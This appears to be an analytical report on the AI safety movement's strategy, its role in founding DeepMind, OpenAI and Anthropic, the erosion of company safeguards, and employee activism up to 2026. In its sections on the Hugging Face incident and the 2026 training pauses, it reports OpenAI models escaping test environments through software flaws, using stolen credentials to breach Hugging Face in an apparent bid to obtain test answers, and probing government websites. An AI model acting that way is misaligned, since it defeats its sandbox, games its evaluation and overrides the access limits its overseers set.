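This may have been a shared error. Grace says people rejected the idea immediately and then avoided the subject, but tended to move towards her view when she argued with them in person. We would expect this if many had picked up the belief from others, though it is her impression of one corner of the community. Jamie Bernardi, one of the 17 experts, blamed a general mistrust of governments among rationalists. Elmore thought people wanted a technical solution because they enjoyed technical work. Either attitude could have led many people to the same conclusion at the same time.

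The conclusion might still have been right for the people who held it. A LessWrong commenter argued that the early rationalists were so bad at politics that they would probably have failed at it or made things worse. By 2024, opponents of a pause also had more specific arguments. Nora Belrose, another of the 17, thought a pause would force safety researchers to test their ideas on weak models, cause a sudden jump when it ended, and drive research to places with looser rules.

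By late 2026, neither the US nor the Chinese government had agreed to slow AI development, so the sceptics were right that a slowdown would be difficult to achieve. But although hardly anyone had tried to bring one about, they had also concluded that it wasn't worth attempting.

Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of the Torchbearer Community, made a related criticism in 2026, saying that AI safety organisations had been trying to persuade lawmakers when most lawmakers had never heard of the issue. If he is right, they could have discovered the mistake in a few dozen meetings. People whose friends have debated extinction for years can easily forget that a member of parliament hasn't. Alfour has a stake in this argument, since his group wants citizens to raise the issue with lawmakers. Once lawmakers have heard of the risk, somebody still has to persuade them to act on it.

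### Money from a few donors

EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, a wiki-style compilation, puts philanthropic spending on AI safety at $110 million to $130 million in 2024. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. There is no reliable figure for its share of the total, partly because any figure would depend on whether to count what AI companies spend on their own safety research. Counting that spending makes the foundation's share look smaller, but the spending doesn't help a campaign group that the foundation has turned down.

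Having several funders helps less if they copy one another. Suppose three funders each reject 30% of good proposals. If they judge independently, all three reject a good proposal 2.7% of the time. If two of them follow the third's opinion, all three reject it 30% of the time.

In 2022, the field gained another rich donor, the Future Fund, which Bankman-Fried financed through FTX. Ahmed and her co-authors write that the fund supported organisations, researchers and media projects that spread the community's ideas. When FTX collapsed that November, the fund dissolved. Groups that relied on it lost their funding at the same time as other groups they might have asked for help. Some organisers in poorer countries left the field as a result.

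Other recipients depended less on the fund. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors had used its grants to take a term off teaching. They had treated the money as an ordinary grant and hadn't asked what the donor wanted to achieve. A professor who lost such a grant could go back to teaching, but an organiser whose whole salary came from the fund had no such option. Nobody seems to have traced what happened to all the recipients.

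The wider community survived. Ahmed had asked her co-authors why their study would still matter if the community dissolved by 2023, but in 2024 she found it bigger than ever. ChatGPT came out the same month FTX collapsed, and the attention it drew may have made up for some of the damage from losing the fund, so the growth doesn't show that the damage was small.

Some donors also have stakes in AI companies. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, invested in Anthropic in 2021, so they could make money if AI advances quickly. They may also believe that Anthropic makes the race safer, and that belief could influence their grants even if they never think about their shares.

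The evidence is hard to explain simply as donors protecting their investments. Tallinn's fund supported PauseAI US for a time, although the group wants to halt the work Anthropic does. The fund later refused support, but its motive can't be inferred from the refusal alone. A better test would be whether funders with investments in AI companies are less likely than other funders to support proposals that would cost those companies money. Even that would miss people who never applied because they expected to be refused.

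Researchers at AI companies often own shares in them. The LessWrong commenter who defended the early technical focus remembered hearing about an international meeting on AI safety where every academic signed the statement but nobody who worked only for a company did. The commenter wanted companies to let safety researchers sell their shares, so the researchers could become more independent without giving up most of their wealth.

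### The case for small expert circles

The AI safety community took the danger from advanced AI seriously about two decades before most scientists did. A more conventional field might have rejected the subject before anyone had developed it. The same commenter recalls journals rejecting some good ideas, including a paper on decision theory, but thinks that writing for academic reviewers usually improves the work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly argues that by building their own intellectual world, researchers escaped academia's baggage but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

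Small circles are also fast. A researcher can post a result on a forum and get comments the same day, while a journal may take months to review it. This speed matters more when companies release new models several times a year.

Members who trust one another can also discuss unfinished or dangerous ideas. Some feared that publicity would start a race to superintelligence, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The fear had some basis, since Bostrom's 2014 bestseller on the dangers of superintelligence partly inspired the founding of OpenAI. Leicht, who opposes building a mass movement, considers the experts' credibility one of the field's greatest assets.

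Trust affects hiring too. After the launch of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate jobs, casebash suggested in *casebash's Shortform* that organisations be more careful about whom they hire to forecast AI progress or evaluate models. Employees who share the mission are probably less likely to leave and use what they have learned to speed up AI, but they are also less likely to tell their employer that the mission is mistaken.

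Members of expert circles seldom check one another's technical results formally. In a pilot for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems' aims compatible with human values. None of them cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. Navaie classified the papers himself, and with such a small sample, the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28%. A donor could pay teams with no ties to the original researchers to repeat a few of the field's most influential experiments each year.

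## How the safety community helped to start the leading AI companies

The small circle of writers, donors and conferences around AI safety also helped to start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies that many of its members now want to slow down. Transformer quotes Daniel Filan, one of the 17 experts interviewed in 2024, who said that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, anyone watching might suspect a mistake.

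The community gave each of these companies a different mix of ideas, people, money and introductions. The importance of each contribution depends on how easily the founders could have got it elsewhere. A small cheque when nobody else would invest can matter more than a huge one ten years later.

### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

In 2010 Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, wanted to build AGI with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Hassabis had been obsessed with AI since his teens, so he didn't get the idea from the safety community. Legg was closer to that community and knew Yudkowsky.

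In 2006, Yudkowsky started the Singularity Summit, the annual conference of his Singularity Institute, with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, who also gave money to the institute. According to *Book Review: The Infinity Machine*, which retells Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, Legg took Hassabis to the conference and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel.

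Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, also credit Yudkowsky with the introduction. Hassabis told them he had prepared for a year and planned to win Thiel over by talking about chess. Mallaby, speaking in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, gave the community the same role but a different setting for that conversation. *Ego, fear and money* places it at a party in Thiel's house, while Mallaby placed it at the conference, with the business pitch at the house the next day.

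Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million, about $2.25 million. Mallaby says they got half the company and that Hassabis had "no plan B", because nobody else would back an AI company whose first product was more than a decade away. Mallaby's account is the best evidence that the community made a difference to any of the three companies. Hassabis might have found another backer eventually, but in 2010 it could have taken him years.

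The community's money mattered less in later rounds. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) calls Jaan Tallinn a critical early investor in DeepMind. But in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, someone who appears to be Tallinn says his fund missed the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company.

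Hassabis also met Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, at a conference that Thiel's fund organised. They later had lunch at SpaceX, where Musk explained that he wanted to colonise Mars in case something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis said the plan would work unless superintelligent machines followed people there. Musk hadn't thought of that, and soon invested in DeepMind.

### Superintelligence, Puerto Rico and OpenAI

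Bostrom's bestselling *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized arguments from rationalist blogs and, Transformer reported, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. Early in 2015, the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. Musk and Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher at Google, signed an open letter there about the importance of AI safety. Both co-founded OpenAI later that year.

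The conference may have been the immediate inspiration for OpenAI, as Landau-Taylor says, but Musk also had other reasons to start the company. He had tried to buy DeepMind in 2014, but Hassabis turned him down because Musk didn't have enough computing power, and Google bought it instead. In July 2015, at his birthday party, Musk argued about AI with Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, who called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. A few weeks later, Musk had dinner with several researchers and Sam Altman, who ran a start-up incubator, and the dinner led to OpenAI.

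Metz and colleagues attribute Musk's decision both to his belief that Page was wrong about the danger and to his anger at losing DeepMind. Mallaby emphasises the desire to win, and says Altman suggested that they could build a more virtuous rival to Google. These motives are hard to separate, because a man who trusts only himself with AI will be angry about losing control of it whether he fears it or just wants to win.

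The idea of safety also helped OpenAI to hire. The lab was small and had no product, but it could offer scientists a moral reason to leave a rich employer. Google tried hard to keep Sutskever. According to Mallaby, OpenAI's founders told one another that Sutskever agreed Google wasn't virtuous, in emails that became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

The safety community gave OpenAI much of its founding argument and gave some of its founders a place to discuss it. Musk and other wealthy people in technology provided most of the early money. Open Philanthropy granted $30 million in 2017, after OpenAI was founded, and Microsoft invested $1 billion two years later. In return for the grant, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy got a seat on the board. Helen Toner, who took over the seat in 2021, was among the directors who tried to remove Altman in 2023.

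### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, who had ties to effective altruism, led OpenAI's work on GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020. He thought the Microsoft deal was making the company too commercial. Five people familiar with the matter told Metz and colleagues that he and other researchers asked the board to push Altman out. When the attempt failed, they left, and in 2021 about 15 engineers and scientists started Anthropic.

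The safety community provided nearly all of Anthropic's early support. Amodei's sister Daniela, another founder, is married to Karnofsky. Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in the first year, and Bankman-Fried's FTX soon put in $500 million. Amazon and Google promised a combined $6 billion in 2023, after ChatGPT had made investors keen on AI. However, the founders had learned to build large language models at OpenAI, so without OpenAI there would probably have been no such team to fund.

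Anthropic's founders can't have wanted to speed up the race, but a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography says OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Anthropic had built one but was holding it back. This restraint achieved little, because OpenAI only had to believe that the product was coming. Mallaby thinks AI companies lost their reasons for going slowly once consumers had taken to ChatGPT, and five months later Hassabis told him, "This is wartime".

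### A warning is also an advertisement

To believe that AI might overpower humanity, people must first accept that it could become extraordinarily powerful. Some who accept this want nothing to do with the technology, while others want to be in charge of it. Talking with Hassabis over lunch made Musk want to be in charge of it.

Mallaby had expected to need tact when he compared AI with nuclear weapons, but the comparison, which frightens most people, can flatter someone who hopes to make history. Altman volunteered that he shared a birthday with Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. Hassabis was delighted that DeepMind's first office stood beside the crossing where the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

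Even if most people react sensibly to a warning about AGI, the few who don't may have a larger effect. Suppose the warning reaches 10,000 talented people and 9,990 decide to stay away from AGI. The other ten are enough to start a company, which can hire people who never heard the warning. Deciding not to found a company doesn't weaken the companies that already exist.

People saw this danger in advance. In 2013 Landau-Taylor asked two leading rationalists, including the head of MIRI, whether raising awareness might inspire people to build AGI faster. Recalling these private conversations twelve years later, he says both already knew the argument and thought this could well happen, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh the risk. He also admits that he wrongly expected a contest with foreign projects, when the race began between American companies seeking profit.

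People who fear AI have a reason to compete once they believe that somebody will build AGI whatever they do. DeepMind's founders thought they could protect the world because they understood the risks. OpenAI's founders didn't trust Google with AGI, and Anthropic's founders didn't trust OpenAI. The founders of each company meant it to be the careful one, but other people came to see it as careless and used that as a reason to compete with it.

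This reasoning holds only if the careful founders reduce the risk by more than their entry into the race increases it. Suppose a careless company is certain to build AGI first if they stay out, and that the chance of catastrophe is 50% if the careless company wins and 20% if the careful one does. If the careful founders join the race and win it 30% of the time, the total risk falls from 50% to 41%. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry, and this adds ten percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the total is 51% and the careful founders should have stayed out.

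The founders also have to judge how careful they are, and the people who most overrate their own care will find the argument most convincing. If twenty groups consider starting a safer company and nineteen decide it would do more harm than good, the twentieth can still start one.

Hassabis had hoped to avoid a race. Like many early AI safety thinkers, he assumed that a single project offered the best chance of safe AI, and he imagined elite scientists working together in a secluded research centre. Google's purchase of DeepMind came with an ethics board, which first met at SpaceX in August 2015. Musk and Reid Hoffman, an investor who later joined OpenAI's board, attended. After the two men backed OpenAI, a rival, Hassabis felt they had listened to DeepMind's plans and double-crossed him.

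### From training programmes to company jobs

Landau-Taylor says rationalists and effective altruists also built a recruiting pipeline for the companies. From 2015, the organisers of EA Global conferences invited heads of AI laboratories to speak and recruit. The practice became contentious in 2022, when prominent community members began criticising the laboratories in public, but it hasn't stopped entirely. He says the pipeline supplied a substantial fraction of the companies' top researchers but gives no count.

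The training programmes' surveys don't settle the matter, because they cover only alumni who choose to reply. A useful count would include everyone a programme trained and separate graduates who test models for danger from those who make models more capable.

Even that division can be hard to draw. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a method of training AI on human judgements, partly as safety research, and OpenAI later used it to turn a raw language model into ChatGPT. As models improve, companies also move more safety researchers to work on making current products behave well. This work is useful, but it leaves them less time to study the dangers of future systems, the concern that first brought them into the field.

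Some of the people Grace argued with in 2022 defended such jobs because they thought that building capable AI taught skills needed for alignment research, and that worried employees could push their companies towards safer choices. The main test of that influence is what happened when employees opposed their employers. The training argument is weaker now than in 2022 because many more independent groups do safety research, though the companies still have the most powerful models to study.

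### What happened to the safeguards

Defenders of the safer companies argue, with good reason, that these companies brought safety research and published policies into an industry that might otherwise have had neither. After Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied stronger models to stronger safeguards, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones. Each company's founders also tried to build in some protection against their own company. DeepMind's founders sold to Google even though Facebook offered them more money, because Facebook wouldn't accept a ban on military use or an independent ethics board.

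Those protections haven't lasted well. *Book Review: The Infinity Machine* reports that DeepMind's oversight board no longer exists and that Google sells military technology to the government. OpenAI began as a non-profit, then created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from Microsoft. When OpenAI's board tried to use its power over Altman in 2023, investors and employees forced it to back down within five days.

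Hassabis was still worried about the race in June 2026, when he warned of a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). Two months later, Axios reported in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) that he was handing over day-to-day control of DeepMind. With less control, he will be less able to make the company act cautiously.

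Anthropic's policy is the best test, since its founders left OpenAI to build AI more carefully. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it removed that pledge from the rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

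Anthropic's reasoning makes sense in a race because a leader that stops alone delays AGI by at most the length of its lead. But a company is unlikely to have a significant lead in a close race, which is when companies have the most reason to cut corners. If all the frontier companies adopted Anthropic's condition and none was far ahead, the condition would not require any of them to stop.

The revision therefore undermines the main part of the defence, that a careful company at the front would stop when it had to, much more than the rest. Anthropic can still do safety research, and the new policy includes plans for improving safety and reports on risk, which outsiders can criticise. Protesters outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 wanted a different promise from AI companies' chief executives, to pause if everyone else paused too. Under that promise, Anthropic would not have to pause unless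 its competitors agreed to.

### The case against the whole strategy

Landau-Taylor thinks the community is now repeating its mistake with governments. It convinced entrepreneurs that AI was the key to the future, and is trying to convince the United States government too. He expects Washington to fund AI for military use, as it has other powerful technologies. He also thinks a slowdown wouldn't help, because American institutions are getting worse and would handle AGI no better in 2035 than in 2025.

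A LessWrong commenter on *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* pointed out that Landau-Taylor, its author, had spent years around the rationalist community, and recalled him being near Leverage Research. Landau-Taylor therefore knew some of the people involved but isn't a detached observer. He also doubts that AGI is coming soon, so he sees less to lose if a campaign to slow it fails.

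Other readers thought he had misunderstood what the extra time was for. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Failed Strategy*, one replied that most people who wanted more time meant to use it for alignment research, which builds on earlier results even while governments decline. This is a good answer to his point about institutions only if researchers make progress, and the same commenter doubted that they could solve alignment in a hundred years. Another, more hopeful commenter listed a decade of advances, including work on what happens inside neural networks, and guessed that the field had spent less in twenty years than the physics laboratory CERN spends in one.

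A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *The Failed Strategy* put some of the blame on bad decisions by AI safety leaders, such as the attempt to oust Altman. The commenter still wanted AI to develop more slowly, so that if dangerous systems cause smaller disasters first, people will have more time to learn from each one. This argument doesn't depend on solving alignment in advance, but it does assume that people can survive and understand the early disasters.

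Landau-Taylor's forecast about Washington has partly come true. By November 2026 Trump was boasting of America's lead in AI and refusing global regulation. But a president can see that AI is important from the money it attracts, without hearing it from AI safety campaigners, so his position is weak evidence that their campaigning backfired.

Insiders have also become more pessimistic. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a three-part essay by a member of the AI safety community, considers whether catastrophe is now both likely and beyond the community's control. The writer concludes that it isn't, but thinks the situation looks much worse than in 2024 and has less faith in the plan the community had then, partly because of what happened to its ideas for governing AI. These are one person's reflections, written very quickly. They are consistent with Landau-Taylor's view that the strategy was wrong,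 but also with the possibility that the strategy was sensible and AI progress overtook it.

### How much sooner did the race begin?

The founders may have made AGI arrive sooner even if, as their defenders often say, others would have built it anyway. Campaigners who want a delay of a few years should care a great deal if their predecessors brought AGI forward by the same amount.

By the end of 2012, large companies had their own reasons to invest in AI. Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto had shown that a neural network could recognise objects with surprising accuracy. The Chinese company Baidu offered them $12 million to join. They held an auction instead. DeepMind soon dropped out, and Google, Microsoft and Baidu bid the price up to $44 million. By then Thiel had stopped investing in DeepMind, partly because he thought AI had become too mainstream. So Thiel's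 money probably let DeepMind start two or three years earlier than if it had had to wait for other investors.

| Event | What the community supplied | What might have happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind raises its first money, 2010 | The introduction to Thiel, who was also a donor | Hassabis might have waited until AI attracted investors around 2012 |
| Musk, Altman and others found OpenAI, 2015 | The argument about danger, and a conference | Musk's rivalry with Google might have been enough |
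| OpenAI expands, from 2017 | $30 million and a board member | OpenAI could probably have replaced the money |
| Researchers leave OpenAI to found Anthropic, 2021 | The motive, most of the founders and early money | The same people might have stayed, or joined Google |

Giving one company a head start didn't necessarily speed up the whole race, because progress also depended on better chips and on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google's researchers invented. Still, if Thiel hadn't funded DeepMind, Google might not have bought it, and Musk would have had less reason to start a rival.

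OpenAI may have had the largest effect on timing because it put a chatbot in front of the public. Google and DeepMind had language models too but hadn't made them central to their plans. If there is a 10% chance that nobody would have founded OpenAI without the safety community, and its absence would have delayed the chatbot race by six months, the expected acceleration is less than three weeks. With a 60% chance and a three-year delay, it is nearly 22 months, and nobody has the evidence to rule out either guess.

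Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. The LessWrong reviewer isn't convinced, because much of the book describes Musk and Altman starting one for reasons unrelated to China, and because countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China have reached agreements on nuclear weapons. The community probably made the race start sooner, mainly by helping DeepMind when few others would and by giving the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to compete. But the claim that it caused the race goes too far, since Google, Microsoft and Baidu were already bidding for researchers in 2012.

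The benefits are just as uncertain. If other people had started the leading companies a few years later, those companies might have employed far fewer safety researchers, or might have hired them under public pressure after the first serious accident.

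## Employees who organise inside AI companies

Employees who try to push their companies towards safer choices mostly do so in private, which leaves little trace. But since 2018, they have also written open letters, walked out and resigned in public, so outsiders can compare what they asked for with what their employers did.

### Where staff get their leverage

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) treats bargaining power as the ability to impose losses on the other side if it refuses to agree, while avoiding or absorbing losses of one's own. Top AI researchers can usually do both. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that they are so scarce that the largest pay packages reached hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best people.

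Employees also know things that outsiders don't, such as what unreleased models can do and what went wrong in testing. A company can tell the public that a protester doesn't understand the technology, but it can't easily say this about its own chief scientist. Some critics think employees who warn about AI are advertising their companies' products or trying to get rules that hurt smaller rivals. Robert O'Callahan, a senior engineer at Google who signed a petition in 2026, says everyone he knows who signed it was sincere. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), he suspects that critics look for hidden motives partly because a sincere warning would be disturbing.

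Several things weaken employees' leverage. Employees often own shares, which could lose value in a pause. Someone with $3 million in shares would lose $300,000 if their value fell by 10%. Secrecy agreements can stop people from speaking even after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped these terms after *Vox* reported them. Employees can also lose their jobs, and those on work visas may then have to leave the country.

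A researcher who can easily move to a rival can credibly threaten to quit. But if she does the same work there, her move slows one company and speeds up another. To slow the race, she would have to stop building frontier models altogether, which is a much greater sacrifice.

The scarcity of researchers, which gives staff leverage, may not last either. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Writing code is only part of research, but if AI takes over the rest, companies will need fewer researchers. Staff would then have the least leverage just before AGI, when they might most want to use it.

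### Getting people to sign first

A company can ignore or punish one signer more easily than a thousand, so most people would rather sign late. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this kind of problem in 1978. In his model, each person joins in once enough others have.

Suppose ten employees agree with a letter. One would sign it alone, two would sign once they saw two names, and the other seven would need to see three, four and so on up to nine. The first person signs, but one name isn't enough for anyone else, so the letter fails. All ten would have been willing to sign if they could have done it together.

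An organiser can spare employees from signing a letter alone by collecting promises privately and publishing the names only when there are enough. Letting people sign anonymously also helps, though somebody has to check that they work where they say. Famous names reassure junior staff. Mild wording also attracts more people, but the signatories may end up asking for very little.

### Google and Project Maven, 2018

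In March 2018, news reports revealed that Google was working on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse footage from American military drones. The next month, 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the work and promise never to build technology for war. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles that ruled out weapons. In October it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract.

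The staff letter against Maven is the clearest success among these letters, because Google had been seeking military work and changed course within two months. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and Google removed the ban on weapons from its principles in February 2025, after nearly seven years.

In August 2018, Google employees learned that the company was secretly building a censored search engine for China, and they wrote another letter. Belfield quotes two anonymous employees who thought opposing one project at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". That November, 20,000 employees and contractors walked out over sexual harassment. The walkout helped end Google's rule that full-time staff must take such complaints to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

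### OpenAI, November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed it. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

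The November 2023 letter won more, and more quickly, than any other letter by AI company staff. It also weakened an important safeguard by making it harder for the non-profit board to overrule the people making money. Any director who considered doing so now knew that the staff might leave.

The signers may not have seen signing as a choice about safety, because the board told them very little about its reasons. Many admired Altman or feared that the company would collapse. They also had money at stake, since OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Once nine in ten colleagues had signed, a missing name would have stood out. Granovetter's process works equally well whether a letter asks for a safeguard or removes one.

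### The right to warn, 2024

Thirteen people signed the next letter, in June 2024. Robins-Early reports in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks* that eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two had links to Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously. The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted protection for employees who went public after those routes had failed.

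OpenAI responded to the letter by saying that it welcomed debate and already had an anonymous hotline. It had dropped its own agreements against criticism a few weeks earlier, so the letter did not cause that change. No frontier company appears to have adopted all of the letter's proposals. In 2025, California passed a law on frontier AI that protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, though nobody has shown that the letter led to it. Legal protection is more useful to employees than a company's promise because the employer can't withdraw it.

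Employees organised over military work again in 2026. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their employers to resist the same pressure. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* noted that both companies were reportedly negotiating to take the work Anthropic had refused. If either had accepted, the Pentagon could still have used AI for these purposes despite Anthropic's refusal.

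### The Hugging Face incident and "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment. They found a previously unknown software flaw that let them reach the internet, then used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's systems. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models were trying to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, concluded in August that they had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

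OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July. A week later, employees of at least eight AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". These tools would include ways to check that every company was slowing down. The employees worried that AI systems might soon design their own successors faster than people could understand or control them.

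akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the launch-day list, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. All but 18 worked for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. The site listed chief scientists and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, near the top. The organisers had probably gathered many of the names in advance, since there were so many on the first day. By early August the total was 1,324, according to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison.

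*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces an early count that put the signers at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The staff numbers came from LinkedIn, and the DeepMind figure may include signers from other parts of Google. The percentages also give recruiters and salespeople the same weight as researchers who would be hard to replace. A much larger share of the most senior scientists signed.

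Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios. The Maven letter had asked an employer to give something up, but the petition asked the government to act, and the signers' employers agreed with them. That made the petition safer to sign, but it also put little direct pressure on the companies.

The wording avoided most of what might have put people off. Signers asked for preparation rather than a slowdown, and the text referred to "pacing" instead of a pause and didn't mention extinction. thezvi thinks it went as far as it could without losing important signers. Nate Soares of MIRI, who wanted a much stronger warning, called it "softpedaling". He objected that a reader could take words like "emerging risks" to mean today's security problems when a signer meant the end of humanity.

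The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the signers disagreed about almost everything else. One OpenAI employee promised to fight against pausing forever. Another, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had spoken to didn't want a pause. So the 1,324 signatures show wide support for being able to slow AI development, but much less about how many employees want to slow it.

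The American government hasn't agreed to what they asked for, and Trump's speech in Shenzhen less than four months later made agreement look unlikely.

### Jacob Coxon and the autumn's dissent

Jacob Coxon signed the petition as an Anthropic employee. In September he resigned and, as Curi reported, publicly criticised the company's safety practices. His warning about superintelligence caused PauseAI's sign-ups to rise sharply. NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested. Giving up that money makes his sincerity easier to believe, but it isn't evidence that his forecast is accurate.

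Someone who resigns can speak more freely but loses access to internal information and can no longer argue in meetings. Coxon's case was unusual because several colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly endorsed his concerns, taking a risk he no longer faced. Their support meant Anthropic couldn't treat the matter as the complaint of one unhappy former employee. Within days of the resignation, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, though he may already have been writing it before Coxon resigned.

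Staff seem to have changed OpenAI's political activity. Greg Brockman, its president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to Leading the Future, a pro-AI political fund that some of the company's researchers had openly criticised. Employees also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California.

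OpenAI said its positions came from what it was seeing in its own technology. Other people close to the companies told Curi that executives expected some regulation anyway and wanted to influence it. The cancelled donation is the best evidence of staff influence, because employees had attacked that specific plan and Brockman then gave it up. Growing public hostility to AI may also have contributed to his decision.

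### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training in the second half of 2026, but they stopped different stages of it. In pretraining, a model learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, it tries tasks and gets rewards for success.

| Company | Dates | What stopped | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | An unreleased model had escaped its test environment |
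| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | A research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet |
| Anthropic | At least six weeks, from November to January, announced on 30 November | Pretraining of its next flagship model | It wanted stronger safeguards first |

Heath (2026) reported the first of these pauses in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* and said OpenAI was also moving resources to safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives the scope and length of that pause. Altman had already said in July that the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training, but it is unclear whether he meant the same pause. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the dates of the second pause.

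Anthropic's delay is longer, but smaller research projects continue, which Amodei admits will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to working on safety and security, and Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that more than 100 others are following. Anthropic also plans to try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one.

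Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A pause by one company delays AGI by no more than that company's lead, but separate pauses by several companies can delay it further. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic had been level, and OpenAI lost 25 days in its two pauses while Anthropic lost 42. If every other developer was more than 25 days behind, AGI would arrive 25 days later. The real delay is probably shorter, since each company kept some of its work going.

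### Staff, incidents or government?

The incidents best explain OpenAI's pauses, since both came after a model had escaped from where it was supposed to be. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own defences, fixed the flaws they found and then resumed training. No public letter from its employees had asked for a pause, and "Pacing the Frontier" carefully avoided asking for one.

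Staff may still have mattered, because somebody inside has to decide how serious an incident is. A company full of people who weren't worried might have fixed the flaw and carried on training. The breach could have given employees an argument they had lacked, and executives could have listened because those employees were hard to replace.

Government pressure was growing too. Nolan describes how the Trump administration held up the release of new models from both companies that summer. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to pace development together. The federal restrictions applied to releases, though, and the state lawmakers spoke after OpenAI's first pause. The Associated Press linked the September pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American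 government websites. Officials could hardly ignore those incidents, which may have increased the pressure.

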